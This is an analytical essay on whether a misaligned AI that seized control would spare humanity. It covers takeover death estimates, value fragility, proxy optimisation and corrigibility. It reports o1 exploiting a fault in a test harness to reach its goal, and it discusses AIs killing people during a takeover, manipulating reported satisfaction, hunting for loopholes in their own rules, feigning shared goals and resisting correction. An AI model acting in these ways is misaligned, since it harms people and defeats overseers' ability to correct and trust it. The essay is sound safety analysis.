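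Yudkowsky adds that if an AI did care about people, the size of the solar system would hardly matter. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need about 800 billion watts. That is five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth, although growing food takes much more sunlight because plants capture so little of it.

### How a small weight becomes a share

Suppose an AI controls all of the sun's output, gives people a share s and keeps the rest. In the formula U = A + wH, the value A from the AI's other aims depends on 1 − s, and people's welfare H depends on s. The share the AI chooses to give depends on the weight w and on how quickly A and H level off as their shares grow.

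Economists often assume that every doubling of resources adds the same amount of value, so that going from 1 to 2 is worth as much as going from 1 million to 2 million. Value is then logarithmic:

U = ln(1 − s) + w ln(s)

The AI does best by giving light to people until a little more would be worth the same to it either way. This happens when

w / s = 1 / (1 − s), so s = w / (1 + w)

When w is tiny, the share is almost exactly w. An AI with a weight of one billionth would give people a billionth of the sun's output, which is more than twice the sunlight that reaches Earth. With a weight of one trillionth, it would give them about 380 trillion watts. That is 19 times the energy people use now but about 1/450 of Earth's sunlight, so the oceans would freeze and people could live only in heated shelters.

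The result is completely different if value rises in proportion to resources:

U = (1 − s) + ws

For each unit of light that the AI gives away, it now loses 1 unit of value and gains w. If w is below 1, the AI does best by giving people nothing, even with a weight of 0.99. One of Greenblatt's readers compared this to buying fruit. If peaches and apples cost the same, someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples.

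In an intermediate case, value grows with the square root of resources. People's share is then roughly w², so a weight of one billionth gives them 10^−18 of the sun's output. That is about 380 million watts, slightly less than the bodies of 4 million people use. How quickly extra resources lose value can therefore matter more than how much the AI cares about people.

An AI might also care only whether people survive, not how much they have. Suppose the value it gets from its other aims rises in proportion to the energy it uses, with the sun's entire output worth 1, and it places a fixed value V on human survival. It spares people if V is greater than the value of the resources it gives up to keep them alive. If it can do that only by leaving Earth in sunlight, V has to exceed 0.45 billionths, Earth's share of the sun's output. But this AI gains nothing by giving people more than the minimum,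 so it has a reason to look for a way to keep them alive that uses less energy, such as moving everyone into shelters and taking the sunlight.

A fixed value on human life can also become too small as the AI's opportunities grow. A reader commenting on Greenblatt's notes at Redwood Research imagined an AI that counts each human it kills as a loss of 1 and each star it gains as a gain of 1,000. Killing 8 billion people would be as bad for it as losing 8 million stars. It would not kill them to get everything in the solar system, but it would for a galaxy of 100 billion stars.

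### Whether an AI's wants would be limited

A powerful agent is safer to live beside if its wants are limited. If half of the sun's output satisfied an AI completely, it could give up the other half without losing anything it wanted, so the slightest concern for people would be enough. If a few power stations satisfied it, people might survive even if it didn't care about them at all.

Yudkowsky doubts that AI systems would be so easily satisfied. He argues that if an AI escaped into the woods and lived contentedly on a 1-kilowatt solar panel, its developer would call it a failure and build another. Similarly, many people stop working once they have a million dollars, but others still try to make billions.

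Yudkowsky's example of a persistent AI is o1, a model OpenAI released in 2024. In a security test, the software o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model searched the network, found a fault in the testing system, started the software and made it print the secret text o1 was supposed to steal. Yudkowsky argues that training on hard problems produces this kind of persistence, and that companies will want more of it because they hope to sell AI that can cure cancer.

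The example shows persistence within a task, not an endless appetite for resources. The chess program Stockfish, another of Yudkowsky's examples, contests every pawn but does nothing to acquire more chessboards. His argument about companies is stronger because it requires only that one of many AI systems has unlimited wants and that the others don't restrain it. He adds that a contented AI might still build tireless assistants to serve it, much as a lazy person might.

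He also argues that if training gives an AI a hundred unplanned wants, at least one of them can probably always be satisfied a little better with more energy. That want would be enough to make the AI enclose the sun, but it would not determine what happens to the others. If the AI adds all its wants into one total, an insatiable want may get nearly all the resources, as in the linear case. If each want instead has a separate share of the resources, a slight concern for people could keep its small share.

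### Christiano and Soares on tiny amounts of kindness

Christiano thinks an AI with many different wants might well have some concern for people among them. In an exchange with Soares, Christiano measured an agent's kindness by the fraction of its resources it would spend helping whatever weak agents happen to exist get what they want. Christiano thinks humans would collectively spend much more than a millionth. They kill cows for a substantial gain, but they would not do so for an arbitrarily small one. Soares and Yudkowsky seemed to be about 90% sure that an AI would spend less than a trillionth, so they would have to expect AI to be a million times less kind than the only intelligent species anyone has observed.

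One possible reply is that kindness may be a human quirk, like enjoying art, and that we shouldn't expect an AI to have it just because humans do. Christiano answered that any species about to build a powerful AI would wonder whether the AI would spare it. People would therefore have asked about kindness whether or not they happened to be kind, which makes humans a fair sample, though of only one species.

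Yudkowsky listed about ten features of human history that made people kind, such as their need to trade favours and their use of empathy to understand one another. He concluded that an AI without this history would almost certainly not be kind. Christiano drew nearly the opposite conclusion, because if ten separate causes each add a little kindness, then kindness can arise in many ways, and other minds may have their own causes of it. For example, developers train AI systems to imitate people, who are somewhat kind, and to behave well towards users.

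The chance that an AI has some kindness can depend heavily on whether its wants arise independently. As a made-up example, an AI might have 100 wants, each with a 2% chance of including some kindness. The chance that at least one does is 87% if the wants arise independently, but only 2% if one feature of training determines them all together.

Christiano found one opposing argument more persuasive. Evolution shaped human feelings before people were clever enough to work out when kindness did not benefit them, whereas developers keep training AI systems as the systems become smarter. If kindness often lowered an AI's score, enough training would remove it. But Christiano thinks training would do almost nothing to remove a very small amount of kindness, because it would so rarely affect the score.

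Soares accepted that people now alive would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on fulfilling their wishes in precisely the right way. But Soares doubted that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. Soares might pay $5 to give all fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could help fish develop into creatures that understand friendship. Soares would then spend nothing on helping fish as they are, despite caring about them. An AI that cared slightly about people could likewise spend nothing on fulfilling their wishes if it would rather use that trillionth for something slightly different.

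Christiano replied that people who tried to help some creatures and found that the creatures hated it would try something else. Helping others get what they want usually includes respecting their independence, and an AI would not need to work out people's ideal values to see that they didn't want to die. This part of the dispute is about concern for a distorted idea of people, which can be dangerous however strong it is, but the amount of concern also matters. Christiano thought an AI with a trillionth part of kindness might only store scans of people's brains, but with a billionth it would not need to let them die.

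The exchange made Soares think it slightly more likely that an AI with more or less random goals would keep people and change them to suit itself, perhaps with a probability of at least 1 in 1,000. Christiano still put the chance that a takeover would kill billions at about 50%, mostly for reasons other than complete indifference. One example of a kind species is too little evidence to estimate confidently how often minds are kind, but it is a better reason to doubt that kindness is almost impossible, which is all Christiano's argument needs.

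### Greenblatt's estimates

In the 2025 notes that also define extinction, Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AI systems took over, about 50% of the people then alive would die, and there would be a 25% chance of extinction. To spare people, the AI systems would mainly lose time while they built shelters or slowed their industry, probably less than a month. They could eventually use the resources of distant galaxies, so Greenblatt estimates that sparing people would take well under a billionth of everything they would ever have. Keeping people only as computer copies of their brains might take a trillionth.

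Greenblatt estimates the danger from three causes of death:

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 15% | 25% chance that a large fraction of people die |
| AI systems that want to kill people or change them drastically | 4% | 8% chance that many people die |
| The takeover itself | 5% | 25% of people die on average |

(The figures for the takeover itself assume that industrial growth has not already caused extinction.)

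The estimate for industrial growth starts with an 85% chance that the AI systems have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. Greenblatt gives a 20% chance that a slight motive would not be enough, so the chance that people have this protection is

0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

There is also perhaps a 30% chance that the AI systems have a large motive, meaning that they would spend more than a thousandth of their resources on people. Greenblatt therefore lowers the 20% to about 15%, which raises the result to 0.72. Some AI systems may not want rapid growth, which raises the result slightly more and leaves about a 25% chance that growth kills a large fraction of people.

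The chances of extinction in the table add up to 24%, which Greenblatt rounds to 25%. If people avoid extinction, Greenblatt expects about 35% of them to die. The expected share of deaths is therefore

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

Greenblatt thinks there is only about a 50% chance that the AI systems would care slightly about people for their own sake. The rest of the 85% comes mainly from possible trade with outsiders. For example, the AI systems might later meet an alien civilisation that would reward them for having kept humans alive. Without any such trade, the chance that people are protected from industrial growth falls from 68% to about 40%.

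A reader who followed the same reasoning could not put the chance of even a slight motive above 10% to 15%. Getting an AI to keep caring about people as it becomes superintelligent would take great skill, and developers with that skill would probably have prevented the takeover, so a takeover is some evidence that the AI does not care. If the chance of a slight motive is 12.5%, the chance that people are protected is only 10%. This objection is serious, but an AI could take over because it cared far less about people than its developers intended and still care more than a billionth.

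### When a slight motive is too weak

An AI would give up less than a billionth of the total value of its future by sparing people only if it is patient, has no rivals and has already won. An AI that discounts the future by 5% a year, like the secure ruler in the earlier tax example, would lose about 0.4% of that value by waiting a month, which is about four million times as much. Greenblatt accepts that impatience could be fatal for people, but adds that an impatient AI would gain less from taking over and be more willing to accept a deal.

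Rivalry further increases what an AI system gives up by sparing people. If AI economies double every year, one that pauses for a month ends up about 6% smaller than a rival that does not. If they double every month, it ends up half the rival's size. Several AI systems that each cared slightly about people could therefore kill everyone unless they agreed to slow down together.

Slight concern also gives people little protection while the AI is still trying to win. Suppose that killing most people would raise its chance of success from 90% to 91%. Sparing them would then mean giving up 1% of everything it hopes to gain, which is ten million times as much as a billionth. Greenblatt thinks that a less powerful AI is more likely to kill on a large scale, because it has more to fear from people. But mass killing could also provoke resistance and lose an AI its human allies. Greenblatt was moderately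 persuaded by the comparison with human coups, which usually kill only a small fraction of the population. One reader objected that coup leaders want living subjects to rule, whereas an AI would not need any.

Another reader argued that "a billionth" is a misleading description of what an AI would give up. If a few billion galaxies are within reach, a billionth of them is a few galaxies, and an AI could do a great deal with those. Greenblatt replied that the relevant kind of concern is a willingness to give up a small fraction of one's resources, however large they turn out to be. Even people who think mostly about total welfare would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

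The two views differ in how they assume the AI values additional resources. If the value is logarithmic both for its concern for people and for its other aims, people get a fixed share of its wealth, so the amount they receive grows as the AI gets richer. If its other aims are linear and only its concern for people has diminishing returns, they get a fixed amount however rich the AI becomes, and that amount could be generous or too small to live on. If its concern is also linear, and weaker than its other aims, they get nothing. Nobody knows which of these cases would best describe a future AI.

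Greenblatt also considers a more ordinary failure, in which an AI has a slight wish to keep people alive but never acts on it. Similarly, few people would arrange to pay a hundredth of a cent to a cause they slightly favour, because making the payment would cost more than the payment itself. Greenblatt thinks this failure is unlikely, since an AI planning an enormous industrial expansion would be better placed to attend to small wishes.

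A later reply to Greenblatt estimated that about 89% of people would die in a takeover, though its writer expected either few deaths or extinction. The writer argued that people would resist if the AI boiled the oceans, so the AI would have to kill them to stop them. Hospitals, power grids and armies can limit deaths for a while, but deaths rise sharply once they fail. The writer compared this with fatal airliner accidents, about half of which kill everyone on board and few of which kill an intermediate share, such as 35% or 50%.

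The writer gave a 29% chance to extinction or the survival of a tiny remnant, an 8% chance to deaths of between 1% and 99%, and a 63% chance to deaths below 1%. These figures also include futures without a takeover. The 89% appears to come from counting only the first two outcomes as takeovers. If about half of the people die in the intermediate cases, the calculation is

(0.29 + 0.08 × 0.5) / 0.37 ≈ 0.89

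That leaves out the possibility that AI systems take over and nearly everyone lives, the outcome that slight concern is supposed to make possible. The argument about resistance is a good reason to think that an AI with only slight concern for people might still kill on a huge scale. The 89% figure adds little to that argument, because reaching it seems to require assuming the answer to the main question.

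### What people spend on nature

Humans are the only powerful agents whose concern for weaker ones we can measure. The United Nations Environment Programme's *State of Finance for Nature 2026* (2026) reports that the world invested $220 billion in protecting and restoring nature in 2023, only $23 billion of it private. That year, $7.3 trillion went to activities that harm nature, more than $30 for every dollar spent protecting and restoring it. Of the $7.3 trillion, $4.9 trillion was private finance, mostly in a few sectors such as energy and basic materials, and $2.4 trillion was government subsidies, according to ELD Initiative's *State of Finance for Nature 2026* (2026).

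The $7.3 trillion mostly paid for things people wanted, such as electricity, food and transport, and the harm was almost always a by-product. The ratio of 30 to 1 therefore reflects the size of the human economy more than how little people care.

The $220 billion is a better guide to their concern. UNEP says in *For every dollar we spend protecting nature, we spend $30 destroying it* (2026) that investment must reach $571 billion a year by 2030 for nature to recover, and that this would be 0.5% of world output. Present investment is therefore about 0.2% of output, or 2,000 times the millionth in Christiano's argument. Much of it benefits people, for example by reducing floods. But even if people spent only a hundredth of it for the sake of wild creatures, that would be 20 millionths of world output.

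Christiano seems to be right about how much people care, but that much concern still isn't enough to protect nature. People invest about 0.2% of everything they produce in nature, less than half of the roughly 0.5% that UNEP thinks it needs. They fall short because protecting nature costs so much. If it cost only a billionth of what they produce, 0.2% would pay for it two million times over. An AI with human levels of concern could therefore be far kinder to people than people are to wildlife, provided that sparing people took only about a billionth of its resources.

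The comparison may also understate what people would be willing to pay, because each country benefits from forests that others protect and so has a reason to leave the cost to them. Rival AI systems would face the same incentive, though a single AI that controlled everything would not.

### What is left of wild mammals

Living creatures are a better test of concern than money. *The global biomass of wild mammals* (Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues, 2023) combines population estimates for several hundred species to estimate the total weight of wild mammals. According to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025), which uses those results, wild mammals make up 5% of the weight of all mammals, humans 36%, and livestock and pets 59%. Cattle alone weigh more than seven times as much as all wild mammals, so being useful to people has done far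 more for the total weight of cattle than human concern has done for that of wild mammals.

Wild mammals made up a much larger share of total mammal weight in the recent past. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025), by the same research group, estimates that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as people and domesticated mammals together. People and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes. The wild total has fallen to about 60 million tonnes, according to the Weizmann Institute of Science's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025). These figures are rough, especially for the nineteenth century. Even today, researchers have population totals for only about 6% of wild land mammal species and estimate the rest with a statistical model.

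Marine mammals have lost about 70% of their total weight since the 1850s, but only about 2% of their species have died out. If the same thing happened to people, more than 5 billion would die, but humanity would not be extinct. Human concern has kept most kinds of mammals in existence without protecting most individual animals. An AI that cared about people the way people care about whales might regard a few million survivors as a success.

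Whales also show how much the timing of concern matters. Industrial whalers killed most of them, mainly in the mid-twentieth century, and the ban on commercial hunting of great whales came only about 40 years ago. By then Britain, the United States and several other whaling nations had already stopped whaling, so they lost little from the ban. Whale numbers have since recovered only partly.

### What Britain paid to suppress the slave trade

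People have occasionally sacrificed much more than a trivial amount to protect others who had no power over them. Between 1791 and 1805, British ships carried 52% of the enslaved people taken across the Atlantic. Parliament banned the trade in 1807, and Britain then spent sixty years trying to stop other countries from continuing it. Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), estimate that this effort cost Britain an average of 1.78% of its national income a year and that about 5,000 British people died in it, most of them from disease.

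Direct spending on naval patrols, courts and diplomacy came to only 0.05% of national income. Nearly all the rest was money that British people could have made or saved if slavery and the slave trade had continued. Merchants lost the trade, exporters sold less to the West Indies, and families paid more for sugar. (The separate items add up to 1.95%. This differs from the total by the amount listed for lost exports to West Africa, which may overlap with the supplies that merchants had sold to slave traders.) Similarly, an AI that spared people would mostly have to give up something it could otherwise have had.

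Mild disapproval achieved very little. By the middle of the eighteenth century, most Britons already thought slavery immoral, but no significant group pressed the government to act until the 1780s. The pressure then came mainly from Protestants outside the Church of England, such as Quakers, Methodists and Baptists. The three largest of these churches included only about 3.5% of the adult population in 1807 and 6% by the mid-1830s. Kaufmann and Pape argue that these Protestants accepted heavy sacrifices more because they saw slavery as part of a corruption that endangered England's own soul than out of concern for all humanity.

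The campaigners also had political luck. The main parties were often so evenly matched that a small, determined group could decide which of them governed. After helping the Whigs to win in 1832, they could demand freedom for the enslaved people in Britain's colonies. A 6% minority in Parliament could get nothing for decades and then get most of what it wanted, whereas in the formula for an AI with logarithmic values, a weight of 6% always produces a share of about 6%.

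Principle still mattered once the policy was in place. Opponents of the naval patrols tried to end them because they were expensive and brought Britain no direct economic benefit. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) describes Gwee and Tan's study of the votes in Parliament, which found that ideology was the main reason for supporting the patrols. This fits with Kaufmann and Pape's point about luck, since luck can explain why the campaigners had so much influence even if members of Parliament voted out of conviction.

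Kaufmann and Pape chose Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade because it was the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. By comparison, rich countries gave an average of only 0.23% of their national income between 1975 and 1996 in development aid that did not require the recipients to buy the donors' goods. Britain's campaign shows that a strong party can give up nearly 2% of its income for people who cannot force it to, but such generosity is very rare.

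It also came too late for many of the people it was meant to help. Slave traders shipped an average of 525,000 people across the Atlantic in each decade from 1811 to 1850, mostly to Brazil and Cuba. And British concern did not reach every weak group. In 1837 a parliamentary committee under Thomas Fowell Buxton, a leading opponent of slavery, condemned the treatment of Indigenous peoples in the British colonies, but by then most of the Aboriginal people of Tasmania were dead.

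## What happens when concern is aimed slightly wrong

A strong party can care a great deal about a weaker one and still ruin it. When the government moved Aboriginal Tasmanians to Flinders Island, officials partly wanted to protect them from settlers. They gave the exiles houses, European clothes and Christian lessons but would not let them go home, and most of the exiles died on the island.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to make such mistakes on a far larger scale, because it could rebuild the world around a slightly wrong idea of what is good. How much a slight error matters depends on the kind of error and how hard the AI pursues its goal.

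### Value fragility

Value fragility is the claim that a small error in what a powerful agent values destroys most of the value of the outcome. Yudkowsky set it out in his January 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, which introduced the example of an agent that shares every human value except the wish for novelty and so repeats one best day forever. He argues that an intelligent mind need not get bored, because human boredom is a quirk of evolution. An agent needs to explore to find out which option is best, but after that it does best by choosing the same one every time.

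The essay has two other examples. An agent might value the feelings people enjoy but not care whether those feelings are about anything real. It would fill the future with minds that wrongly feel they have made a discovery or helped a friend. Or an agent might make real discoveries but place no value on consciousness, so nobody would be there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether this last case is possible.

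He claims that human values have more than one part whose loss would ruin everything, but not that every error is fatal. He would welcome a future of strange beings with pleasures he cannot imagine, but thinks they will exist only if something that has inherited human values in detail steers towards them.

### Why a good stand-in can fail at the extremes

*An even deeper atheism* discusses "extremal Goodhart", the closest thing Carlsmith has found to a general argument for fragility. The name comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once officials use them to control something. In the extremal version, a stand-in for a goal matches the real goal well in ordinary cases, but a powerful agent searches a vastly larger range of possibilities for the one that scores highest on the stand-in. At that extreme, the stand-in may have nothing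 to do with the goal, so the winner is probably no better than a random arrangement of matter, which is worth nothing to anyone.

Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines near San Francisco that share a track for many stops. A passenger's choice of train matters very much, but only once the lines split.

Carlsmith does not regard this as a proof. A stand-in for a goal may also keep matching it indefinitely, so the argument needs an account of when and why the match would fail.

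### A theorem about incomplete goals

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models goals that leave something out. In the model, the state of the world is a list of quantities that a person cares about, and more of each is always better. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one quantity means less of another. Each quantity has a minimum. The person cannot change the world directly, so they give a robot a goal that mentions only some of the quantities. The robot then improves its score step by step and gets as close as it can to the highest score the limits allow.

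One example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community, and they value the sum of the four. They include only revenue and engagement in the system's objective, because well-being in particular is hard to measure. People's attention is limited, so the squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100.

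In an example with made-up starting figures, revenue and engagement are 3 each, and variety and well-being are 6.4 each, for a total of 18.8. As the system raises revenue and engagement, variety and well-being fall, but the total rises at first. It reaches 20, the highest possible, when all four are 5. The system's own score is still rising then, so the system continues until revenue and engagement are 7.1 each and variety and well-being are zero. The total is then 14.1, well below where it started.

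Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the robot's changes settle down, every quantity missing from its goal ends up at the lowest value it can take. If one were higher, the robot could improve its score by lowering that quantity slightly and using the freed resources to raise something in its goal.

This need not be a disaster, since the minimum may be tolerable. Their main theorem gives conditions under which it will be one. It requires that, for every level of value u, however low, the set of possible world states at least that good is compact. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. Under this assumption, the robot will bring the world down to u or lower if a quantity missing from its goal can fall far enough.

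The proof starts from the acceptable states, meaning those at least as good as u. Because this set is compact, one state in it has the highest score on the robot's goal. From that state, the robot can raise its score slightly by further lowering a quantity missing from its goal, unless that quantity is already at its minimum. The highest possible score therefore lies outside the acceptable states. If the robot's score keeps rising, it will eventually exceed the best score of any acceptable state, and from then on the world is worse than u.

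The assumption about compact sets is reasonable for many human values. It holds, for example, if further increases in each quantity bring less and less benefit relative to the resources they require, if the benefits and resources used for different quantities add up, and if each unit of increase always requires some minimum amount of resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the assumption is necessary, because without it some incomplete goals let the robot improve its score forever while the world keeps returning to an acceptable state.

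The theorem applies whatever search method the robot uses, but only if the robot never stops and nobody changes its goal. It covers only quantities that the goal ignores completely.

### Omitting, underweighting and replacing a value

A smaller example shows why complete omission matters so much. Suppose that an agent splits a budget of 1 between x and y, and that the true value of the result is

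ln x + ln y

The best split is half each. If the agent knows only about x, it spends everything on x and drives y to zero, where the true value is minus infinity. If it gives y a hundredth of the weight of x, it maximises

ln x + 0.01 ln y

It then spends 0.01 / 1.01 of the budget on y, or about 1%. We can measure how bad these mistakes are by finding the smaller budget that would be just as good if the agent split it perfectly.

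| Weight on y compared with x | Share spent on y | Equally good budget, perfectly split |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 1 |
| A half | 33% | 0.94 |
| A tenth | 9% | 0.57 |
| A hundredth | 1% | 0.20 |
| Zero | 0% | 0 |

Giving y half the weight it deserves is only as bad as losing 6% of the budget, and even giving it a hundredth of the weight it deserves leaves the equivalent of a fifth of the budget. If the agent later makes the budget a thousand times larger, y receives about 10 units even with the hundredfold error, which is 20 times what a perfect agent could have given it at the start, but it still receives nothing if the agent leaves it out entirely.

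These results are mild because the value is logarithmic. As with the share formula for minimal concern, an agent whose values rise in proportion to its spending would give y nothing whenever y has less weight than x.

An agent can also put the right weight on the wrong thing. Let y be spending that makes people's lives better, and suppose that the agent values how satisfied people say they are. It can raise their answers by improving their lives, or by spending an amount m on manipulating them, which works ten times as well. The agent maximises

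ln x + ln(y + 10m)

The agent correctly spends half of its budget on people's answers, but all of that half goes to manipulating people and none to improving their lives. Before it could manipulate anyone, m was zero and it split the budget perfectly, so nobody could have found the fault by watching its spending then. Neither more resources nor more concern would fix the fault.

### Ways to care a little and still ruin people's lives

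Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a slight concern for people would be enough, mostly because an AI might replace them with something else. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine an AI that has picked up a small preference for "free people getting what they want", and they list ways it might satisfy that preference.

An AI whose concern for people is aimed slightly wrong might grant every wish within some energy limit, and so end humanity when somebody wishes for it. If it kept people apart so that they couldn't kill one another, most of them might still ruin their own minds or lives with careless wishes. It might satisfy wishes for revenge as readily as wishes for love, or hold humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might let people change but nudge them towards changes that suit it. It might count nearly all living things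 as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Or it might copy everyone's brain into a computer and leave the copies alone, in which case the first to master the system would rule the others until the stars burn out.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations and expect reality to be stranger. They also think an AI's other preferences would distort any preference it had for people. Humans who want to preserve nature might still remove the parasites that eat animals alive, if they could. Similarly, an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably also want to change them.

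Most of the outcomes on the list leave people alive, so they are better evidence that a slightly kind AI could deny people a good life than that it would kill them. Christiano argued in the exchange with Soares that an AI could easily tell that people don't want to die. This argument applies less strongly to the subtler harms, because recognizing which of their wishes people would regret takes much more understanding than recognizing that they want to live.

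Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI could, in principle, have a goal that refers to humanity and to whatever people are trying to do. Designers then wouldn't have to write down every human value with the right weight, and they could be wrong about many of them, because the AI would look to people for the answer. Yudkowsky and Soares think today's methods are far too crude for this. The AI would still need the right idea of "humanity" and of "trying". More importantly, it would have to let people change it when they found a mistake, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect that willingness to be hard to preserve as the AI becomes more capable.

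### Whether training leaves holes in an AI's values

The AI researcher Katja Grace thinks the classic examples of the fragility of human values test the wrong sort of error. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she points out that each example removes one value entirely. The examples show that the result is bad when a value is missing, but they show little about what happens when every value is slightly off.

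Faces are "fragile" in the same sense as human values, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong. Yet image generators that learn from photographs hardly ever leave out the nose. A child drawing from memory might, and someone listing all human values from memory might forget boredom. Grace suspects that writing values down seemed closer to the plan in 2009, and that people kept the conclusion after AI developers turned to learning from examples. Grace also does not know of a value system that is close enough to ours to come out of extensive training but is still a disaster, and asks for a description of one.

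Jenner and Treutlein (2022) argue in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* that existing work already answers Grace's objections or that a slightly different version of the argument avoids them. The usual answer to her example of AI-generated faces is that an image generator produces typical faces, whereas a powerful agent looks for whatever scores highest. When researchers have searched for the image that a classifier most confidently labels as a given object, they have often found patterns that people can't recognise as anything. An AI could likewise recognise ordinary good lives well and still give its highest score to something worthless.

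Yudkowsky's position has also changed. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, he says the book does not rely much on the old fragility thesis, because current methods are too poor to bring an AI's values that close to human values. He now expects an AI to get some parts of human values roughly right in training, but the outcome that best satisfies those parts outside training to be nothing like what its makers hoped for.

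Grace has a good case that omission is unlikely in the budget example, because a system that learns from a huge amount of human writing would probably pick up a value as common as the wish for novelty. Small errors in how much weight the system gives each value may also do little harm. But the manipulating agent had no missing value that anyone could have noticed, and it is an example of what Grace asked for, a small error with terrible results. Whether training tends to produce agents like that is a separate question. Grace accepts that training could go badly wrong if it produced an AI that understood its situation and only pretended to share its makers' goals, since the AI's real goals could then be almost anything.

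### Whether the argument also applies to other people

People's values differ, and Grace uses this to question how precise an AI's values must be. If human values span a range, a future shaped by an AI whose values fell within that range would be no worse, on average, than one shaped by other humans. Even one person might arrive at different values depending on how a long period of reflection went. An argument that misaligned AI would be bad therefore has to show that the AI's values would not be close enough to human values, rather than just that they would be imperfect, and nobody knows how close they need to be.

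Carlsmith points out that extremal Goodhart, as people usually state it, sets no limit on how small a difference in values can be and still be fatal. Some of his friends would be content with endless repetition of the best experience, or with pleasant experiences that aren't real. By Yudkowsky's standard, their ideal futures would be nearly worthless. Two utilitarians might agree about almost everything today, but given enough power, one who wants to maximise happiness would fill the universe with bliss, while one who wants to minimise suffering would empty it of life.

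If any difference in values is fatal when someone has great power, the danger comes from a person's future self as well as from friends, because reading a book or falling in love can change a person's values a little. People should then trust nobody with great power except themselves as they are at this moment. Carlsmith does not attribute this view to Yudkowsky, and offers it as a sign that something is missing from the argument.

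One possible answer is that people would agree if they thought for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient claim that nobody has yet defended. Yudkowsky himself holds that reality corrects false beliefs, such as a mistake about gravity, but not values, so someone with unusual goals may never run into anything that changes them. If this is why an AI's values would drift as it reflected, human values should drift too.

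A better answer, which Carlsmith accepts, is that AI systems differ from people far more than people differ from one another. Humans share bodies, genes and a long history, and the differences among them may be too small to matter. But anyone who gives this answer concedes that some errors are harmless, and must then show that an AI's errors would be larger. Carlsmith thinks plenty of humans would make a much better future than one full of paperclips, even if they pursued their own values with enormous power.

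### Motives that only have to rule things out

In a later essay, written shortly before starting a job at the AI company Anthropic, Carlsmith grants for the sake of argument that value is fragile when an AI pursues long-term outcomes as hard as it can. But Carlsmith argues that developers should not build such an AI. They should aim for one that follows instructions and turns down any chance to seize power, a target with more room for error.

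Carlsmith imagines two AI systems. One refuses to lie because it values honesty. The other values "schmonesty", a slightly different idea that led to the same behaviour throughout training. The second AI is safe as long as schmonesty also forbids the dangerous lies it will actually have the chance to tell, even if schmonesty differs from honesty in some cases a philosopher could invent. Humans also disagree about what counts as a lie in odd cases, and they can still trust one another.

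Recognising something requires a less accurate concept of it than maximising it does. A program that sorts photographs can use a rather strange concept of a cat and still label nearly every cat correctly. If it had to produce the most cat-like thing possible, the strangeness would matter far more. Carlsmith thinks a scruple such as honesty works more like sorting. The AI first discards the actions that break the rule and then chooses among the rest on other grounds, so it never looks for the most honest action.

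Carlsmith also lists ways this could fail. People will want AI systems to pursue some long-term results, such as profits over ten years, which gives those systems a reason to look for gaps in their own rules. Suppose an AI's idea of honesty wrongly permits 1 in 10,000 dishonest plans. If the AI comes across one dishonest plan by chance, it will almost certainly reject the plan. If it searches through 100,000 dishonest plans for one that its idea of honesty permits, it can expect to find about ten.

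An AI can also give a rule too little weight and break it when enough is at stake, or give it too much weight and be too cautious to be useful. The AI might come to understand the world in new terms to which its old idea of lying no longer applies. Advanced minds may also tend to resist a life of taking orders. These problems would arise even if the AI had a perfectly human idea of honesty, so Carlsmith regards them as separate from the problem of strange values. Strange values do, however, make the AI's behaviour harder to predict.

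Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Carlsmith that an obedient AI is a better first target than one with perfect values, but they expect developers to miss that target too. Carlsmith is more hopeful, especially about moderately capable systems that could not easily take over anyway, and would use them to help find safer ways of building stronger ones. But Carlsmith considers it extremely dangerous to rely on the strange motives of an AI smarter than people, and wants developers never to have to.

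### An AI that accepts correction

AI researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, correction can make up for an incomplete goal. Suppose that x is 0.8 and y is 0.2 in the budget example. A little more y is then worth four times as much as a little more x, so the person tells the robot to increase y and stops it when x and y are equal. Increasing only y is the right goal until then, though it would be ruinous if the robot pursued it forever.

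Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a person can keep improving the world by giving a robot a series of incomplete goals, each of which mentions what matters most at that moment. The robot must not waste resources, change the world faster than the person can react, or interfere when the person changes its goal. They also consider a robot that keeps everything outside its goal unchanged. This prevents the disaster too, but it is hard to arrange when nobody can list everything the robot must leave alone.

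Christiano argued in *Corrigibility* (2017) that an AI's willingness to accept correction could start out imperfect and improve. Suppose an AI wants to satisfy the preferences of the person in charge but only roughly knows what they are. Even then, it can infer that the person would like it to understand them more accurately. The AI will therefore help to correct itself, and if it designs a successor, it will try to make that one more accurate as well. Christiano compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a small stumble leads back to the path, whereas other people picture the task as crossing a balance beam.

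Such an AI would need to predict that people want the off switch to work and don't want anyone to mislead them, but it would not need a detailed theory of human values. Christiano thinks these predictions are easy and that a smarter AI would make them more reliably.

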